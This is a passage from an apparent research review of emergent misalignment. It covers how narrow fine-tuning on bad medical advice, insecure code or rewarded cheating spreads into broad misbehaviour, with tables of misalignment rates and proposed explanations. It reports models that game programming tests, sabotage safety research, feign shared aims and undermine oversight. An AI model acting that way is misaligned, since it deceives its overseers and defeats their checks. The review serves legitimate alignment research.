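| None | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| The same with 5% selected safe data | 1.5% | 52.4% |

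The safe data were ordinary helpful answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. Adding them removed most of the spread and left the narrow behaviour intact. A general solution now raised the loss on the safe answers, so it was no longer the easiest solution. The KL penalty, which Kaczér and colleagues applied on the training data itself, also weakened the narrow behaviour. In another experiment, the penalty stopped the model from learning arithmetic with swapped operators, and accuracy stayed at 0% instead of reaching 30%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

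When a model learns a narrow solution, its behaviour has to depend on some feature of the input, which may not be the subject matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, although the questions were still not about programming. The model's behaviour apparently depended on whether the task looked like coding.

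### Which tokens carry the effect

Masud and Parvez asked which words in the bad medical advice were responsible. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that was already misaligned and whose weight change $\Delta\theta$ was public. For each token $y_t$ in 6,849 training answers, they calculated how much that change raised the token's log-probability:

$$s_t = \log p_{\theta_0 + \Delta\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

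Suppose a training answer says that a drug is "perfectly safe", and fine-tuning raises the probability of "perfectly" from 2% to 10% at that position. The word's score is log(5), or 1.61. If the probability of the drug's name rises from 60% to 63%, the name scores 0.05. Scoring needs no further training, only a pass over the text with the old weights and another with the new ones. To check the scores, Masud and Parvez repeated the calculation with a quarter of the weight change, which approximates the inner product of the token's gradient with the update. The two rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81.

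The positive scores were concentrated in a small share of the 409,330 tokens. The top 1% accounted for 9.6% of the total positive score, the top 5% for 32% and the top 10% for about half. Medical terms were rare among the highest-scoring tokens, but words that expressed assurance or played down a risk were common, such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe", "just" and "unnecessary". Fine-tuning had therefore most increased the kind of language that makes the ibuprofen promise an overclaim.

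High scores alone don't prove that these tokens cause the spread, so Masud and Parvez trained new, smaller models on the same advice, masking the loss on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. For comparison, they trained other models with a random 40% masked. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to eight non-medical questions, with 100 answers to each.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
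|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The drop is too large to be sampling noise, and it appeared in two model families. But the two masks did not remove equal amounts of training. A token the model already gives a probability of 60% can gain at most 0.51 in log-probability, whereas one at 2% can gain up to 3.9. High-scoring tokens therefore tend to be those with low initial probability, which also have the highest loss. The mask on high-scoring tokens covered 40% of the tokens but considerably more than 40% of the loss.

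So the models may have avoided misalignment partly because they learned less of the bad advice. This is a serious possibility because Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment rises as the loss falls. On flawed answers that Masud and Parvez held out from training, the masked Llama model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after full training. Its perplexity was 3.7 times that of the randomly masked model on assurance words but only 1.3 times on medical terms, so it had still learned some of the medical content. A fairer control would mask random tokens with equally high loss.

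The role of confident wording is even less certain. Masud and Parvez compared tokens to which the original model gave similar probabilities, to check that assurance words did not score highly just because they were rare. In Llama, assurance words were still about 1.9 times as common among the top tokens as elsewhere, but in Qwen the ratio fell to 1.1. Their word list is also crude, since it includes "not", "should" and "healthy". It covers only 5.3% of all tokens, so at most 13% of the masked tokens can have been on it. The masking experiment shows that the high-scoring tokens matter as a group, but nobody has tested masking only the assurance words.

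Masud and Parvez used one set of medical advice, one training run per condition and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a hidden trait from another model's seemingly unrelated text, gives some reason to expect that a few tokens carry much of the effect in other settings too. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), an average of five tokens per response accounted for about 70% of the measured difference between text from a biased model and what a neutral one would write. But removing such tokens may help less as the data grow. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) masked the first token in each example at which the two models differed. This reduced a measure of the trait from 2.0 to 1.1 with 10,000 examples, but only from 8.5 to 7.1 with 60,000, so the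 rest of the text must have carried the trait too.

### Personas, prompts and style

The best-known explanation is that the bad data makes the model act like a different character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice in fields from health to car maintenance, and training on any one of these fields produced broad misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to find what had changed. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and adjusted each one to see whether it affected misalignment.

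The most influential feature had responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although behavioural tests still found no misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more active would lower the loss on every bad answer at once, but would also bring out the rest of that character's behaviour. This would explain why the general solution is efficient.

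Nadaf causally tested a similar idea. He found a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B's internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one, even when both said the same words. When he blocked those directions throughout training on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so the directions may be necessary for learning the bad advice at all, not only for generalising from it.

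Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play different characters. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose either end of the scale for 73% of its answers, up from 19%. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so a good part of the change doesn't depend on the code being insecure.

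Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning completely changes a model's character. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training prompts in the original model's internal activity. The nearer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved on it, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told a model in its prompt to be evil, distance made no difference. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the strongest relation, so behaviour on single prompts is probably harder to predict.

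Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice. This cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers was similar in models trained on medical and financial advice, but nearly unrelated in models trained on medical advice and insecure code. These results are hard to reconcile with a single evil character that every bad dataset switches on. They still fit a weaker version of the explanation, in which the character accounts for the kind of misbehaviour and similarity to the training data determines where it appears. Gu and colleagues found a weaker dependence on similarity to the training data when Mask-DPO corrected factual errors, so useful changes may follow the same pattern.

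Jiachen Zhao and colleagues proposed another explanation based on the prompt, the piggyback hypothesis, in June 2026. Masud and Parvez describe it as locating the effect in the model's representations of the input. Zhang and colleagues report results consistent with this kind of explanation. They used the original model's internal activity while it read a prompt to predict how well a fine-tuned model would behave on that prompt, and explained 20–50% of the variation. Fine-tuning also shifted the representations of training and test prompts in similar directions. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that the behaviour depended on features of the prompt, since a request for a Python string triggered it.

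None of these explanations requires the training answers to be harmful, and in some experiments they weren't. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found emergent misalignment in models trained only to express unpopular tastes. In one such dataset, used by Li and colleagues, an assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. Zhang and colleagues saw some misalignment after training on the highest-voted answers from a chemistry forum, though the most downvoted answers caused more. Some of the misalignment may come from the models forgetting earlier safety training.

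The most relevant result for feedback on wording comes from Magnus Jørgenvåg and colleagues, who in 2026 used reinforcement learning to reward harmless features of style, such as poor rhetorical appeals. According to Masud and Parvez, this also led to broad misalignment. Puri and Prakash report that, after a short warm-up, the effect was stronger than when models imitated the same number of examples. Rewarding a tone of voice can therefore change much more than the tone. Jørgenvåg's result also makes Masud and Parvez's result about confident wording more plausible, although a poor rhetorical appeal is a rather different fault from a false promise.

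### When learned cheating spreads

Emergent misalignment can also begin when a model learns to exploit a reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic described a model they had trained on real programming environments where it could cheat. As Jose and Stastny recount in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways. It cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to share its trainers' aims.

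Anthropic's remedy was to tell the model, in a system prompt during training, that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the misconduct did not spread to other behaviour. This method, called inoculation prompting, works like the educational framing of insecure code. It changes the context, and so what the cheating means, but leaves the rewarded behaviour the same.

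Jose and Stastny reproduced both results in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When a prompt described cheating as aligned behaviour, the model cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated.

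They then tried to teach the same attitude in advance by training the model on 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model came to approve of cheating and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models without this preparation (0.37 to 0.55 per run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). So a model's stated view of a behaviour is a poor predictor of how training on that behaviour will affect its other behaviour.

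Other attempts at replication were less successful. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families learned to cheat reliably, but misalignment was inconsistent. Much of the increase in misalignment came from two tests, one of which gives the model a chance to frame a colleague. They tried reframing on one 7-billion-parameter model and saw no clear benefit. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, but it did become more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight.

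Jose and Stastny suggest that cheating spreads to other misconduct because pretraining has already linked the two. If so, the exploits that models find at step boundaries may spread less, because ordinary text seldom treats splitting a calculation into too many steps as dishonest. Adding an easy problem so that a judge will approve a wrong answer is closer to fraud, so it would be the better exploit to test for wider effects.

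### From whole responses to marked spans

In most of the imitation experiments, the model learned from every token of every answer, and all the answers were bad. A trainer who marks an overclaim penalises only a few tokens of an otherwise good answer, usually one the model wrote itself.

Narrow training can change broad behaviour even without bad answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model received only a score for each answer, and it became broadly misaligned. The researchers infer that a general solution must be easy to specify, probably because the model already represents it. This makes it more plausible that a small signal on a span could also change a general disposition. But the score applied to the whole answer, as in Jørgenvåg's and Anthropic's experiments, so none of these results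 shows that marking six words would be enough.

The training method makes a large difference even with identical data. Puri and Prakash took 1,000 medical questions, each with a harmful and a sound answer, and used three methods to train models to favour the harmful answers. They tested the models on 799 new pairs, about seven-eighths of which came from other fields, such as law and home safety. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer.

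| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| Language model after imitating the harmful answers | 54.2% | 46.3% |
| Language model after DPO on the pairs | 66.8% | 30.0% |
| Reward model before training | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model after training on the pairs | 87.6% | 91.5% |

The language models' scores show which answer each model gave a higher probability, which did not always match what it wrote. On open-ended questions, models that had imitated harmful answers gave misaligned replies 1.2–8% of the time, while models trained with DPO gave none in 800 replies. A preference trained on marked pairs can therefore spread to how a model rates other text without appearing in the answers it writes, which is a reason to test token-level DPO on free writing.

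The reward models changed most, which matters for methods that train a judge on marked spans and then use it to train another model. If the judge learned a bad rule about medicine from physicians' marks, it might apply that rule to legal advice too. Even a harmless preference can have some effect. After Puri and Prakash trained the Llama reward model only to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, it favoured harmful answers in 9.5% of the test pairs.

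Unmarked training text may determine how far local feedback spreads. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the researchers changed the prompt "I feel bored" to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The safe recipes had taught the model where the behaviour did not apply. Span-level feedback could accidentally have the same effect. If trainers penalise overclaims in medical answers but reward programming answers that contain them, the model may learn to avoid overclaiming only in medicine.

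Spreading the marks over several subjects should help. When Nadaf split a fixed amount of bad data among four fields, broad misalignment increased more than he could explain by combining separately trained models or by the variety of the data alone. The same might hold for corrections, but most of this research studies how bad behaviour spreads, and good behaviour may not spread as easily.

The main evidence in the other direction comes from Wang and colleagues, who almost entirely reversed the misalignment from insecure code by training on 120 examples of secure code. Training on the same number of correct health answers left only 0.5% of replies misaligned, so correct answers in one field could repair behaviour in others. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly fast recovery, but traced most of it to differences in response length between the good and bad data. Recovery is also easier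 than learning a new disposition, because the model had behaved well before the bad training. A model that has always overclaimed may have no better earlier behaviour to return to.

Masud and Parvez's data could be used for a more direct test. One model could train on good medical answers with a penalty only on words that express more certainty than the evidence supports, and a second could get the same total penalty spread over whole answers. If the first model also stopped promising that a software patch "will definitely stop the crashes", but still answered no when a patient asked whether antibiotics cure a cold, then the word-level penalty itself would have produced a general disposition.
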